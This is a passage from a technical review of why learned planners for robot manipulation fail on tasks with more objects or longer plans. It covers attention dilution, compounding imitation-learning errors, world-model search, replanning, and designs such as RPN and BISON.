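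None of these remedies is complete. Chen and colleagues point out that neither a network with a fixed number of rounds nor a logic with a fixed number of variables can cover every domain that a fast algorithm can solve.

### Attention that spreads out

Transformers need no chain of messages, since every object can draw on every other in one step. The network gives each object a score for its relevance, and the softmax function turns the scores into weights that add up to one:

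weight of object i = exp(score of i) / sum of exp(score of k) over all objects k.

The output is the average of the objects' contributions, using these weights.

If the right object scores 5 points above each of the others, its exponential is about 148 times each of theirs. Its weight among n objects is then about 148 / (148 + n − 1).

| Objects | Weight of the right object |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.94 |
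| 100 | 0.60 |
| 1,000 | 0.13 |

With 1,000 objects, 87% of the output comes from irrelevant objects, even though the relevant object still scores 5 points higher than each of the others. To keep its weight at 0.94, that advantage would have to rise to about 9.7.

Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024) proved in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* that this must eventually happen. If the gap between the highest and lowest scores never exceeds δ, none of n objects can have a weight above exp(δ)/n. They also showed that the gap has a maximum in any transformer that applies softmax attention to its whole input and takes that input from a finite vocabulary. This maximum can be high, though. In Gemma 2B, a small Google language model, they measured an average gap of 5.69 on a text of about 4,000 tokens, which limits any one token to a weight of about 7%. But the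 gap reached 14.78 in some parts of the network, which is too large for the bound to limit a token's weight in a text of that length.

They also trained a small network with a single attention step to find the largest item in sets of up to 16. It was right 98.6% of the time with 16 items, 89.7% with 128, 53.8% with 1,024 and 12.4% with 16,384.

One response is to sharpen the weights as the input grows. If the network multiplies all scores by the logarithm of n, an advantage of 5 among 10 objects becomes 15 among 1,000, and the right object gets more than 99.9% of the weight. This helps only if the right object has the highest score, and each added object is another chance for a wrong one to score higher. Veličković and colleagues sharpened the weights according to how spread out they already were, without retraining. Accuracy rose from 53.8% to 57.7% with 1,024 items and from 12.4% to 14.0%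 with 16,384, so dilution was probably not the main reason for the remaining errors. The researchers suggest replacing softmax, removing irrelevant items before averaging, or limiting attention to a neighbourhood.

Sharpening can make attention too concentrated. *SSA* (2025) describes a failure opposite to dilution, in which large numbers in the input push the scores so far apart that a single token gets all the weight, whether or not it is relevant. In a robot planner, the larger coordinates of a larger workspace could cause this failure while the added objects cause dilution.

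The evidence from planning is indirect. In the table of triangle networks, the version with attention solved no Logistics tasks, while the version that merges all triangles with a smooth maximum solved 75%. Ståhlberg and colleagues believe the softmax in attention is responsible, because its output depends on the number of objects and so takes values that never occurred in training. But the two networks differ in other ways, and the attention network did better on tasks that require a single tower of blocks, solving 16 of 17 while the other solved 14.

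### Sums and distances outside the training range

The last step of message passing adds up the object vectors. If the vectors stay about the same size, the sum for 100 objects is about ten times the sum for ten, so the final part of the network receives inputs outside the range it was trained on. An average stays in range but loses detail, because each block contributes a tenth of the result with ten blocks and only a thousandth with 1,000. A maximum avoids both problems but doesn't reflect how many objects share a feature, so one misplaced block gives the same result as fifty.

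Sums do less harm in practice than this suggests. The standard network in the triangle experiments uses a sum, and after training on Gripper tasks with up to 14 balls, it solved all 18 test tasks, which had 16 to 50 balls. This is likely because the error due to the number of objects is about the same for every option, so the policy can still rank the options, as GSP's policy can.

Requiring exact distances does more damage. In the 2022 experiments, Ståhlberg and colleagues trained the same network in two ways. Let V(s) be the estimate for state s, and let s′ range over the states one action away. The strict version penalises any departure from

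V(s) = 1 + min V(s′),

which holds everywhere only if V is the true shortest distance. The relaxed version requires

V(s) ≥ 1 + min V(s′),

so some action must always lower the estimate by at least one. Both versions also penalise estimates below the true distance or above twice that distance.

After training on four to seven blocks, the network with the relaxed rule solved all 20 test tasks, which have 9 to 17 blocks, while the network with the strict rule solved none. Finding a shortest plan in the blocks world is NP-hard, so no quick calculation is likely to give the exact distance at every size. A network can fit the distances of small tasks, but what it learns does not generalise to larger ones. The relaxed rule lets it learn a simple strategy whose plans are somewhat longer than necessary.

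A policy that never outputs a distance may avoid the problem. The policy-gradient method of Ståhlberg and colleagues also aims for short plans, yet its policy solved all 23 blocks-world test tasks, which they call surprising. For search heuristics, whether the model estimates distances seems to matter less. Of the 900 competition tasks, a linear model that Chen and colleagues trained to rank states solved 520, and one they trained to estimate distances solved 502.

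### Objects that have nothing to do with the goal

A kitchen robot that has to boil potatoes can ignore most of what is in the kitchen. Conventional planners often begin by listing every possible action, including those on irrelevant objects. A task with 20 blocks has 800 possible actions, and adding 100 irrelevant blocks raises that to 28,800.

Silver, Chitnis and colleagues (2020), in *Planning with Learned Object Importance in Large Problem Instances*, train a graph network to predict which objects the planner needs. The network gives each object a score between 0 and 1, and a loop uses the scores as follows:

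1. Keep the objects named in the goal and all others that score at least 0.95.
2. Delete every fact about the remaining objects, and run an ordinary planner on this smaller task.
3. Check the resulting plan on the full task. If there is no plan, or it fails the check, lower the threshold to 0.95², then 0.95³, and so on, and plan again whenever this adds an object.

In their example, the robot has to put block B on block D, while A is on top of B and C stands to one side. The first planning attempt includes only B and D and fails because A is in the way. The second succeeds because it also includes A, which scores above 0.90. C scores 0.03 and is left out.

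The loop makes the method tolerant of the network's mistakes. If the network leaves out a relevant object, planning takes longer, but in the worst case the planner ends up working on the full task. Keeping an irrelevant object only reduces the time saved.

A program labels the training data automatically. It takes a small task, removes one object, and runs the planner again. If the plan still works on the full task, the object stays out. The program repeats this until every remaining object is necessary, and the network learns to predict which objects remain.

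Silver and colleagues trained on 40 small tasks per domain and tested on 10 much larger ones, with a limit of 120 seconds. The times below are averages over successful runs.

| Domain | Objects in test tasks | Named in the goal | Planning with all objects | Planning with predicted objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gripper | 200–400 | 20–40 | 24.5 s | 0.5 s |
| Blocks | 100–150 | 20–25 | 7.5 s | 0.6 s |
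| Miconic | 2,200–3,200 | 100 | 87.7 s, 6% failed | 21.6 s, 4% failed |
| Tireworld | 2,601–2,809 | 1 | 24.6 s, 1% failed | 4.4 s, 8% failed |
| Tower of Hanoi | 13–18 | 10–15 | 3.2 s | 3.4 s |
| Simulated robot arm | 1,003 | 2 | all failed | 2.1 s |

Hanoi needs every object, so there is nothing to gain from leaving any out, and the loop adds little time. In Tireworld, where a car has to reach its destination despite flat tyres, planning became faster but failed more often. A simple rule that starts from the goal objects and adds whatever is directly related to them was as fast as the network in Blocks. The rule took 8.6 seconds on the robot arm tasks and failed on 98% of the Miconic tasks.

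When a task needs several identical objects, scoring objects one at a time can't select just the number needed. If a recipe takes three eggs and the fridge holds twelve identical ones, all twelve get the same score, so the planner gets either all of them or none.

### Crowded tables

In the symbolic blocks world, the table always has room for another block. The simple strategy that works there for any number of blocks depends on this, because it starts by taking every tower apart and putting the blocks on the table. On a real table with a reachable area of 60 by 60 cm, only 36 blocks fit if each is 5 cm wide and the gripper's fingers need 5 cm gaps. With more blocks than that, the same strategy can run out of space.

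Crowding also blocks grasps. Suppose that to grasp a can, a gripper needs a region covering 2% of the table to be free of other cans. If the cans are placed at random, the region is free 82% of the time with 10 other cans and 13% of the time with 100. In a symbolic planner, "the can is clear" usually means only that nothing is on top of it, so the planner would treat both situations alike.

Cameras add another source of error. If a vision system gets each object right 99% of the time, independently of the others, it gets every object right in 90% of scenes with 10 objects and 37% of scenes with 100. Accuracy is likely to be lower in real scenes, because crowded objects hide each other.

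Silver and colleagues tested some of this with a robot arm that has to carry one can to a stove and then to a sink without hitting the other cans. The network takes in the objects' positions, and it gave high scores to the cans around the target, the stove and the sink, even though the goal does not mention those cans. The planner could then ignore most of the remaining cans, and it solved every test task. But the positions come straight from the simulation, so nothing is hidden from view. The test tasks also all have 1,003 objects, so they don't measure how success changes with crowding.

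### What more training data can and cannot fix

The original version of Spanner appears to need only better data. The policies of Ståhlberg and colleagues failed when a task had more spanners or nuts than those in training. C2 is sufficient to recognise dead ends, the states from which the goal is unreachable, so the logical limit did not cause the failures. When they replaced the learned distance estimates used in training with exact ones, coverage rose from 68% to 100% without any larger training tasks. They suspect that the original training had visited too few dead ends.

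More varied training data should also help with shortcuts based on names and with judging which cans are in the way, since a suitable network can already represent the right answer. Training on larger tasks widens the range of sums and distances in the data, but a task several times larger than those may still produce values outside that range.

More training data only partly overcomes the limits of depth and attention. Training on larger sets of objects can teach a transformer to separate its attention scores further, and training on longer corridors can teach a graph network to use all its rounds of message passing. But if the number of rounds and the gap between scores are bounded, some larger task will require more than those bounds allow.

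Extra training data can't help a standard graph network distinguish the two Logistics states, because the network gives both the same estimate whatever its weights are. The designer has to add facts, use vectors for pairs of objects, or include a search that looks ahead. A network with 18 outputs also needs a new design before it can plan for a fourth block. If the plan depends on where there is room to put things down, the planner needs a description of the free space, which a list of facts about which block is on which does not contain.

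## Why do longer tasks break a learned planner?

Success falls as plans get longer, even when the number of objects stays the same, partly because every added step is another chance to fail. Rearranging six blocks, for example, can take a plan of one skill or fourteen, and the longer plan doesn't give the network larger sums or more objects to spread its attention over.

### Multiplying the risks

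Suppose a robot completes each step with probability p, regardless of what happened before, and a single failure ends the attempt. The probability of completing H steps is then

p^H.

| Success per step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.5% | 0.003% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 90% |

If a task doubles in length, the error rate per step must roughly halve to keep the overall success rate constant. The success rate per step, p, also depends on what counts as a step. If a skill consists of 256 control steps and succeeds 98% of the time, the equivalent success rate per control step is 99.992%.

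Real errors are rarely independent, so p^H can overestimate or underestimate the chance of success. If the arm knocks over a tower during the third skill, it has to attempt the fourth in a scene unlike any in its training data, where it is more likely to fail again, and p^H is too high. If the gripper drops a block back on the table, p^H is too low, because the robot can pick the block up again with one or two extra skills. If the block falls to the floor, the chance of success may drop to zero however reliable the remaining skills are.

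### One mistake leads to others

Much of the theory about task length concerns imitation learning, in which a policy learns from an expert's demonstrations. The simplest form, behaviour cloning, trains the policy to predict the expert's action in each recorded state. Let ε be the probability that the policy chooses a different action in a state the expert visits, and let each step cost between 0 and 1. Ross and Bagnell proved in 2010 that over H steps the policy can cost up to H²ε more than the expert. In outline, with the same ε at every step:

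1. Until its first mistake, the policy only reaches states that the expert would also reach. The probability that the first mistake comes at any particular step is therefore at most ε.
2. After that mistake, the robot may be in a state that no demonstration covers. The proof assumes the worst, which is that the policy pays the full cost at every remaining step.
3. A first mistake at step 1 costs H, one at step 2 costs H − 1, and so on. The expected extra cost is at most ε(H + (H − 1) + … + 1) = εH(H + 1)/2, which is no more than H²ε.

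If a mistake can affect every later step, an error rate of 1% per step means the extra cost can reach 0.55 over 10 steps and 2.1 over 20. If each mistake affected only its own step, the figures would be 0.1 and 0.2.

Errors do compound this badly in some problems. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites a 2006 example by Kääriäinen in which a model predicts each item of a sequence from the one before. By his formula, a model that errs 1% of the time when the previous item is correct can make about 29 mistakes in 100 items when it predicts from its own outputs.

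The quadratic growth comes from knowing nothing about what the policy does after a mistake. Ross and colleagues collect the missing data with a procedure called DAgger:

1. Train a policy on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Let the policy act, and record the states it reaches, including those that follow its mistakes.
3. Ask the expert for the right action in each of those states.
4. Add the answers to the data, retrain on everything, and return to step 2.

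The extra cost is then at most about uHε, where ε is the error rate in the states that the policy itself reaches, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over right afterwards. The bound comes from starting with an attempt in which the expert makes every choice, then handing the steps over to the policy one at a time, beginning with the first. Each of the H handovers adds at most u times the probability of a mistake at that step.

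If the expert could recover from a mistake within a few steps, as with a block dropped on the table, u is small and does not depend on H. If a mistake ruins the rest of the task, u can be as large as H, and the bound is again quadratic in H.

### When the penalty disappears

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that under certain conditions ordinary demonstrations are enough to avoid any penalty for length. They train the policy with the log loss, which grows as the policy assigns a lower probability to the expert's action, and which developers also use to train language models. With n demonstrations from an expert who always acts the same way in the same state, the policy's expected reward falls short of the expert's by at most

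8R · log(2|Π|/δ) / n

with probability at least 1 − δ. R is the highest total reward an episode can give, and |Π| is the number of policies that training can choose from. H does not appear in the formula. If the robot earns a reward of 1 for finishing the task and nothing otherwise, R is 1 at any length.

The proof is based on whole attempts rather than single steps. The policy and the expert go through the same states until they first choose different actions, so the probability that they differ somewhere in an attempt is the same whichever of them is in control. An attempt in which they differ loses at most R, so there is no need to count the mistakes that follow the first one.

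The result assumes that training can find a policy that matches the expert exactly. If it can't, the remaining mismatch may add a loss that grows with H. The result also assumes that the policy uses the same parameters at every step, since a separate set for each step makes log|Π| grow with H. If the robot earns a reward at every step, R grows with H and the loss can grow in proportion. If the expert also sometimes chooses at random, the number of demonstrations needed for such a task can grow with H².

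Foster and colleagues tested the prediction by training imitators at several horizons. The loss did not grow with the horizon for Walker2d, a simulated walking figure, or for the Atari game BeamRider, where longer episodes repeat the same behaviour. It grew when the task was to close nested brackets in the right order, because longer strings require a more complex expert. Manipulation tasks include both kinds. Moving ten blocks one by one into separate bins repeats one behaviour, while taking apart interlocked towers may require a more complex policy for longer plans.

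The absence of a penalty refers only to the number of demonstrations, since each one still takes longer to record.

### Arms move by continuous amounts

A policy that chooses among a few named actions can match an expert exactly. But a robot arm moves by continuous amounts, so a policy that moves it 31.3 mm when the expert moves it 31.4 mm already differs from the expert. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, give a simple learning problem in which the average error shrinks in proportion to 1/n but the probability of an exact match stays at zero. Counting the attempts that contain no difference is then useless, because every attempt contains one.

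A planner's reliability on long tasks depends on whether small errors shrink or grow from one step to the next. Suppose each step adds 1 mm of new error. If the system reduces existing error by 10% per step, the total never exceeds 10 mm. If existing error stays as it is, the total reaches 50 mm after 50 steps, and if it grows by 5% per step, the total reaches 209 mm.

Simchowitz and colleagues proved that errors can grow exponentially even in a stable system, where the effect of any disturbance dies out quickly both without control and under the expert's control. For some such tasks, the loss over H control steps is at least proportional to 1.05^H times the smallest error achievable on the expert's data, up to a ceiling. The factor 1.05^H is 1.6 after 10 steps and about 130 after 100. The result covers any policy that responds smoothly to the current state alone and whose randomness, if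 any, is the same in every state.

The proof uses two systems that a learner cannot distinguish from the demonstrations alone. Each system has its own expert, and each expert's corrections would destabilise the other system. A policy that scores well on the demonstrations will therefore amplify its own errors in at least one of the two systems.

The proof covers the worst case. It shows that good demonstrations and a stable robot do not guarantee safety from compounding errors, but it does not show how often such errors arise in real tasks. Foster and colleagues found no penalty on Walker2d, which also has continuous actions.

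The results assume different things about the learner:

| Result | How the loss can grow with H | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Ross and Bagnell | H² | A known error rate in the expert's states, and nothing about other states |
| Ross and colleagues | uH | An expert who labels the states that the policy reaches |
| Foster and colleagues | Not at all, if total reward is bounded | An exactly learnable, deterministic expert and shared parameters |
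| Simchowitz and colleagues | Exponentially, on some tasks | Continuous actions, unknown dynamics and a smooth policy without memory |

All of them also assume that the demonstrations are as long as the task, so none covers a planner trained on three-skill demonstrations and then given ten-skill tasks.

Action chunking, which robots already use, can prevent exponential growth in error. The policy outputs a chunk of several actions, and the arm executes them all before consulting the policy again. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) proved in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* that chunks above a fairly short length prevent this growth if the system is stable without the policy. An arm usually meets this condition when the policy outputs target positions and a fast low-level controller tracks them. Predicting a chunk, executing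 only its first action and then predicting again does not give the same protection.

For unstable systems, no method that learns only from the expert's normal demonstrations can rule out exponential growth in error. Zhang and colleagues instead disturb some of the expert's movements during recording but store the action the expert intended, so the data include examples of how the expert corrects small deviations.

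*Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2026) tested the common explanation that chunks help by leaving fewer decisions to get wrong. On Libero-10, a set of simulated manipulation tasks, a policy that chose one action at a time from the current image succeeded 19.8% of the time, compared with 88.7% for one that executed chunks. But a policy that still made a decision at every control step, using an image from several steps earlier, reached 86.8%. The older image comes from before the latest drift, so it is more like the training data. On Tool Hang, a harder task, the delayed policy reached only 51.6%, compared with 75.2% for chunks, so the delay does not fully explain why chunks help.

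### Search, prediction and execution

Search-based planners often use a world model, a learned model that predicts how an action will change the scene. Such a planner can fail because it never considers a good plan or mispredicts a plan's outcome. Even a good plan fails if the robot can't carry it out.

The number of possible plans grows exponentially with their length. With 16 skills available in every state, there are about 17 million sequences of six skills and 7 × 10^16 sequences of fourteen. A planner can check only a tiny fraction of the longer ones.

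Prediction errors build up because the model uses its own predictions as inputs. To predict the scene after a sequence of actions, a conventional world model predicts the result of the first action, feeds that prediction back in with the second action, and repeats this for each remaining action, as *Parallel Predictive World Models for Accurate and Efficient Long-Horizon Planning* (2026) describes. Several methods reduce the resulting error, but *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) concludes that none eliminates it.

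Larger steps help with long predictions. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) compares a model that predicts two seconds ahead in up to 16 small steps with one that uses a single step. The single-step model was less accurate up to one second ahead but more accurate beyond a second and a half.

A model's accuracy over one step is a poor guide to how well it plans over many. In *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026), a reproduction of an earlier world-model study, three versions of a model differed sevenfold in one-step error. On the longer task, planning with either of the two most accurate versions worked less well than taking random actions.

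A planner can fail even with perfect predictions if it doesn't look far enough ahead. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026) replaced the learned model with the simulator itself, which makes no prediction errors. Planning still failed when the target lay beyond the last imagined step, because none of the imagined futures came close enough to the target for the planner to tell which was best.

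However, a planner can look ahead over just a small part of the task at a time. *PILOT* (2026) describes a system in which a video model generates images of intermediate goals, and the planner works towards one at a time. The system succeeded in 68.8% of attempts across four manipulation tasks, more than when it planned directly for the final goal.

### From one skill to fourteen

In *Flow Policies as Actions of Skill-Level World Models*, Matoses Gimenez, Papuc and colleagues (2026) tested these causes separately with a simulated arm and six blocks. The arm's skills are moving a block to a free region, stacking it on another block, taking it off a stack, and staying still. For every length k from 1 to 14, they made 100 tasks whose shortest solution takes exactly k skills. Every version of the planner attempted the same 1,400 tasks and could use up to k + 5 skills on each. The number of blocks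 never changes, so the results separate the effect of length from that of object count.

A learned motion policy turns each skill into 256 control steps. The world model predicts the scene at the end of each skill, so evaluating a 14-skill plan takes only 14 predictions. The planner searches for a sequence of skills whose predicted result is close to the goal, executes the first skill, observes the scene and plans again.

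The versions differ in how the planner sends instructions to the motion policy. The best one uses a label for the skill, the block and the target, and hand-written rules about which skills are possible. It solved 93% to 96% of tasks at every length up to six skills. Its success rate fell from seven skills onwards and was near zero beyond twelve.

Another version uses a code that specifies which object moves and where it goes. The system learns this code by comparing scenes before and after a skill, so nobody has to label the demonstrations. It solved 92% of single-skill tasks, and on tasks of two to five skills its success rate was between half and three quarters of the rate achieved with the label. With a learned code that does not refer to particular objects, the success rate fell from 79% on single-skill tasks to 5% on six-skill tasks.

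For comparison, Matoses Gimenez and colleagues trained a world model on small arm movements. One skill takes about 38 of these movements. The model solved 1% of the tasks that required one skill and none that required more, and planning further ahead or using more computation didn't help. It succeeded in 9% of the tasks where the block had to move less than 10 cm.

Execution errors cannot explain why the label version fails on long tasks. Given a label, the motion policy carried out the right skill 98% of the time. At that rate, the p^H model predicts 89% success on tasks with six skills and 75% on tasks with fourteen. The planner did better than predicted on the six-skill tasks, because it had spare turns to correct a failed skill, but far worse than predicted on the fourteen-skill tasks.

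The main problem was the search rather than the world model. On one 14-skill task, the model scored an optimal plan's distance from the goal at 7 to 20 and that of random plans at about 300. Its scores therefore separated a good plan from random ones, but the search rarely produced a good plan. At each level, the search keeps the 32 partial plans that seem closest to the goal and drops the rest. Many necessary moves, such as setting a block aside to reach the one beneath it, bring the scene no closer to the goal, so the search can drop the right plan before its later moves do.

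Keeping 256 partial plans instead of 32 did not help, which suggests that the problem is how the search ranks plans rather than how many it keeps. In one 14-skill task, swapping two towers, the early moves happened to reduce the predicted distance. The label version solved that task in 87% of trials, so it can solve at least some tasks this long.

The hand-written rules account for much of the label's advantage. Without them, the success rate fell by 10 to 47 percentage points, depending on task length. The rules alone are not enough, since a planner that picked a permitted skill at random each time solved no tasks.

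These results come from one simulated domain, with one world model trained for each version. The planner also received exact block positions. When the label version used positions estimated from camera images instead, it lost an average of only one percentage point on tasks of up to six skills.

### Valid plans and missed grasps

In an experiment with a real robot, execution was the larger obstacle. Redondo Garcia, Matoses Gimenez and Alonso-Mora (*Learning Task and Motion Plans from Real Demonstrations with Hybrid Flow Matching*, 2026) trained a robot with a wheeled base and an arm to build a tower from three cubes spread over three tables. A single network generates the list of actions and the motion together, without any search. It learned from 109 demonstrations of 4 to 18 actions each, recorded by people steering the robot.

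The researchers enlarged this small dataset by using what remains of a demonstration after each action as another training sample. A recording with ten actions gives ten samples, nine of which start partway through the task. These partial demonstrations also prepare the network to replan from the middle of a task. An earlier diffusion-based design produced valid plans 8% of the time when trained only on whole demonstrations, and 62% when trained on partial ones as well.

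The table shows results for scenes from 12 further demonstrations, averaged over three training runs. A plan is valid if its actions are possible in the given order and achieve the goal. Task completion comes from a simplified simulation. The version with renamed cubes also trains on copies of each demonstration with the cube names swapped, so that it can build the tower in any order.

| Version | Valid plans | Valid plans, 13 or more actions | Completed without replanning | Completed with replanning |
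|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic training | 68% | 10% | 38% | 53% |
| Full training | 76% | 33% | 40% | 53% |
| Full training, renamed cubes | 76% | 53% | 26% | 36% |

Full training produced more valid plans than basic training, but the completion rate with replanning stayed at 53%. Most failures were grasps or placements that missed by a few centimetres, which a better plan does not fix. The version with renamed cubes made the best long plans but completed the fewest tasks, because its scene encoding made its movements less accurate.

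The drop in valid plans at 13 or more actions is mostly due to unfamiliar scenes. In scenes from the training demonstrations, more than 95% of plans were valid at lengths up to 17 actions, so the network can represent plans that long.

When the robot replanned after every action, completion rose from 40% to 53% overall, and from zero to between 10% and 30% on the longest tasks. Redondo Garcia and colleagues found that these rates matched their predictions from the success rates of individual actions in the demonstrated scenes. The position in which earlier actions left the robot did not make later ones less reliable, so errors did not compound in the way the quadratic bound allows. A completion rate of 20% over 15 actions corresponds to a success rate of about 90% per action.

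Grasping is easy in the simulation because a cube attaches to the gripper from up to 9 cm away. The researchers tried 30 new arrangements of the cubes on the real robot, which also replanned after every action. The robot built the tower in about 30% of runs with plans of up to six actions and in 10% of runs with plans of eight or more.

### What replanning can repair

Replanning starts from the current scene, so errors in the old plan's predictions do not carry over into the new one. The robot can also correct a failed action. In the tower experiment, 8% to 10% of simulated attempts recovered after a failure, which could account for most of the 13-point gain.

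Repeating the failed skill is often not enough. If the robot drops an object on the way to a shelf, it can't place the object by trying again, because it has to go back and fetch it first. On household tasks in *MobiAgent* (2026), a version of the system that could only retry the current skill succeeded in 40% of attempts, and one that could also change the sequence of skills succeeded in 65%.

A new plan can introduce new mistakes, so replacing the whole plan is not always best. The system in *ReEnvision* (2026) checks the remaining actions and changes only those that no longer fit. It left 86.8% of the remaining plans unchanged and replaced 2.1% completely. On a benchmark of long task chains, it completed an average of 8.36 tasks in a row, compared with 7.74 when it replanned everything. On the shorter tasks of another benchmark, the two approaches performed almost equally. The planner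 in *I Won't Know Until I Try* (2026) looks for a short detour back to the existing plan. It completed all ten runs in a recovery test.

Recovering from a failure also takes time. In *VLCP* (2026), a system that rewrites the robot's control code mid-task recovered from 27.3% of failed pick-and-place attempts. On longer tasks, the robot still had to place the object after recovering the grasp, and often ran out of time.

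Replanning does not help a planner that makes the same mistake each time it plans. The planner of Matoses Gimenez and colleagues observed the scene and searched again after every skill, yet it failed on nearly all tasks of more than twelve skills. Each new search ranked partial plans by the same misleading distance.

Replanning cannot undo a mistake that makes the goal unreachable. *NovaPlan* (2026) gives the example of doing steps in the wrong order, so that one step blocks access to something the robot needs later. Suppose each skill has a 5% chance of failing, and one in five failures makes the goal unreachable. Without any recovery, the robot completes a 50-skill task in 8% of attempts. If it has unlimited time and recovers from all the other failures, a 1% risk per skill remains, so it completes a 50-skill task in 61% of attempts and a 200-skill task in 13%.

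## Which designs keep working when the planner must also move a robot?

A robot needs a motion for every action in its plan, so a planner that handles hundreds of symbolic blocks may still fail with ten physical ones. The designs that have worked best on larger tasks separate the choice of skills from the motion, as two-level planners do. These designs differ in how they learn to choose skills and in what people have to supply.

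### Working backward from the goal

*Regression Planning Networks* (Xu, Martín-Martín and colleagues, 2019) reports an early controlled comparison of several planners, trained on a grid with six doors and six keys. Some doors are locked, and each key fits only the door of its own colour. The agent had to open two particular doors in training and four or six in testing. The total number of objects never changes, so the test varies only the number of relevant objects and the length of the plan.

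The end-to-end network takes in the scene and the final goal and directly outputs the next intermediate goal. The full method, RPN, instead runs four networks in a loop:

1. The first checks which parts of the goal already hold, and the program drops those.
2. The second predicts, for each pair of remaining parts, whether one has to come before the other. The program picks a part that can come first.
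3. The third predicts whether a low-level controller can achieve that part from the current state. If so, the controller runs.
4. If not, the fourth predicts what has to be true beforehand. This becomes the new goal, and the loop starts again.

Xu and colleagues also tested versions with only some of these abilities.

| Version | Two doors (training) | Four doors | Six doors |
|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end | 81.2% | 1.2% | 0% |
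| Working backward only | 92.2% | 18.2% | 0% |
| Splitting the goal only | 99.7% | 46.0% | 21.1% |
| Full RPN | 99.1% | 91.9% | 64.3% |

The end-to-end network probably collapses on four doors because a goal with four parts is an unfamiliar input. RPN reduces the goal to one door at a time, so most of its predictions resemble those it made in training. Accumulating errors cannot explain the collapse, because the network's 81.2% success rate on two doors corresponds to about 90% per door, which would give 66% on four.

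Working backward matters most when a new task combines two familiar ones. In a second test, the planners learned to open a locked door and, separately, to reach a tile behind an unlocked one. They then had to reach a tile behind a locked door. The end-to-end network succeeded 3.2% of the time. The version that only splits goals succeeded 7.8% of the time, because this goal has just one part and can't be split. The version that only works backward succeeded 100% of the time, and full RPN 98.8%.

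RPN still failed on a third of the six-door tasks. In 21% of episodes, it got stuck because no part of the goal was within reach and it did not predict a step to take first. Its training included very few scenes in which all six doors were shut.

In a simulated kitchen, RPN learned from image patches to cook two dishes with three ingredients, and succeeded in 97.2% of tasks with three dishes and six ingredients. The end-to-end network scored 0% on these larger tasks, but it had scored only 5% on tasks of the training size, so its failure is weak evidence about how well it generalises to larger tasks.

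Training RPN requires both an expert program that labels every intermediate goal and a graph of which goals depend on which. If those labels leave out a dependency, the network can't learn it from anything else.

### Rules without object names

BISON, the two-level system that Chen and colleagues trained on three-object demonstrations, also works backward from the goal, but only during learning. It starts from a written domain and a labelling function, a program that turns the robot's measurements into symbolic facts. It then learns the rules in three steps.

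First, the labelling function converts each demonstration into a sequence of symbolic states. Wherever the facts change, the program searches the domain for an action whose preconditions held before the change and whose effects match it. The matched actions reduce a long recording of motor commands to a short list of skills.

The second step is goal regression, which computes what must hold before an action for the goal to hold after it. For a set of goal facts g and an action a with fixed effects,

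facts needed before a = (g minus the facts that a adds) plus the preconditions of a.

This applies only if a does not delete any fact in g. The program repeats the calculation for each action in the demonstration, from last to first.

Third, the program replaces the names of objects and places with variables. Suppose a robot starts at the door, goes to the table, picks up a cup, goes to the shelf and puts the cup there. The table shows the four resulting rules, starting from the end of the demonstration.

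| Rule | Action | Facts needed just before it | Rule with variables, if x belongs at place p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Put the cup on the shelf | Robot at shelf, holding cup | If the robot is at p holding x, put x down |
| 2 | Go to the shelf | Robot at table, holding cup | If the robot is at q holding x, go from q to p |
| 3 | Pick up the cup | Robot and cup at table, hand empty | If the robot and x are both at q and the hand is empty, pick up x |
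| 4 | Go to the table | Robot at door, cup at table, hand empty | If the robot is at r, x is at q and the hand is empty, go from r to q |

To act, BISON uses the lowest-numbered rule that fits the current facts and an unmet part of the goal. If ten cups are on the table, rule 3 fits all ten, and BISON picks any one. It then uses rules 2 and 1 to deliver that cup, which completes that part of the goal, and starts on another. If someone takes a delivered cup off the shelf, its part of the goal is unmet again, so BISON fetches the cup again without replanning.

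A graph network with fewer than 33,000 parameters turns each chosen skill into motor commands. It learns by imitating the demonstrations, and its input covers the robot, the skill and only the objects the skill names. The input is therefore the same size whether the robot picks up a lone block or one of ten. But the network also receives no information about other objects in the robot's path. Chen and colleagues' tests suit this design because each block goes to its own spot and none has to be stacked.

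### From three objects to ten

The tests use four tasks for a simulated arm. In Blocks, the arm moves each block to a spot of the same colour. In Factory, a new block appears whenever the arm places one of the original blocks. In Colour, a machine first gives each block a random colour. In Gacha, a box dispenses blocks of random colours, and the arm has to fill a tray for each colour required. In a second version of each task, blocks can jump away from where the arm put them. The table shows BISON's average success with one to ten objects, after training on 200 demonstrations with three objects.

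| Task | Blocks stay put | Blocks may jump away |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks | 99% | 95% |
| Factory | 97% | 62% |
| Colour | 54% | 99% |
| Gacha | 65% | 64% |

The overall average is 79%, and the best trained models often matched a hand-written expert policy. The Colour results are the opposite of what one would expect, because jumping blocks should make the task harder. Chen and colleagues trained new motion networks for each version, so the gap probably reflects how well that training went rather than the rules. They attribute failures mainly to the motion network, which can let the robot drift into positions unlike those in the demonstrations, and suggest using DAgger or reinforcement learning to fix this.

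End-to-end graph networks did much worse. On the plain Blocks task, one that received only positions scored 0%, and one that also received the symbolic facts averaged 33%. Their success rates often dropped when tasks had more than six objects. Task size alone can't explain the 0% score, since that average includes tasks with one to three blocks.

The planning baselines are a fairer test of BISON's learned rules because they combine a conventional planner with the same kind of motion network. One of them, a planner that allows for uncertain outcomes and replans when its plan fails, even uses the same network weights, according to Chen and colleagues' project page. Some of these baselines also reached 98% or 99% on the plain Blocks task. So a task this simple, with up to ten objects, doesn't require learned rules, provided someone writes the domain, which BISON also needs.

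The rules help more when the world is harder to predict. The planners fail in Gacha because they cannot plan for blocks that don't exist yet. But in Factory with jumping blocks, BISON's average of 62% is only slightly above the two replanning baselines' 59% and 51%, and results varied widely around all three averages. The rules are also faster on very large symbolic tasks. With the arm left out, LAMA struggled with a few hundred objects within a 100-second limit, while the rules can handle 10,000.

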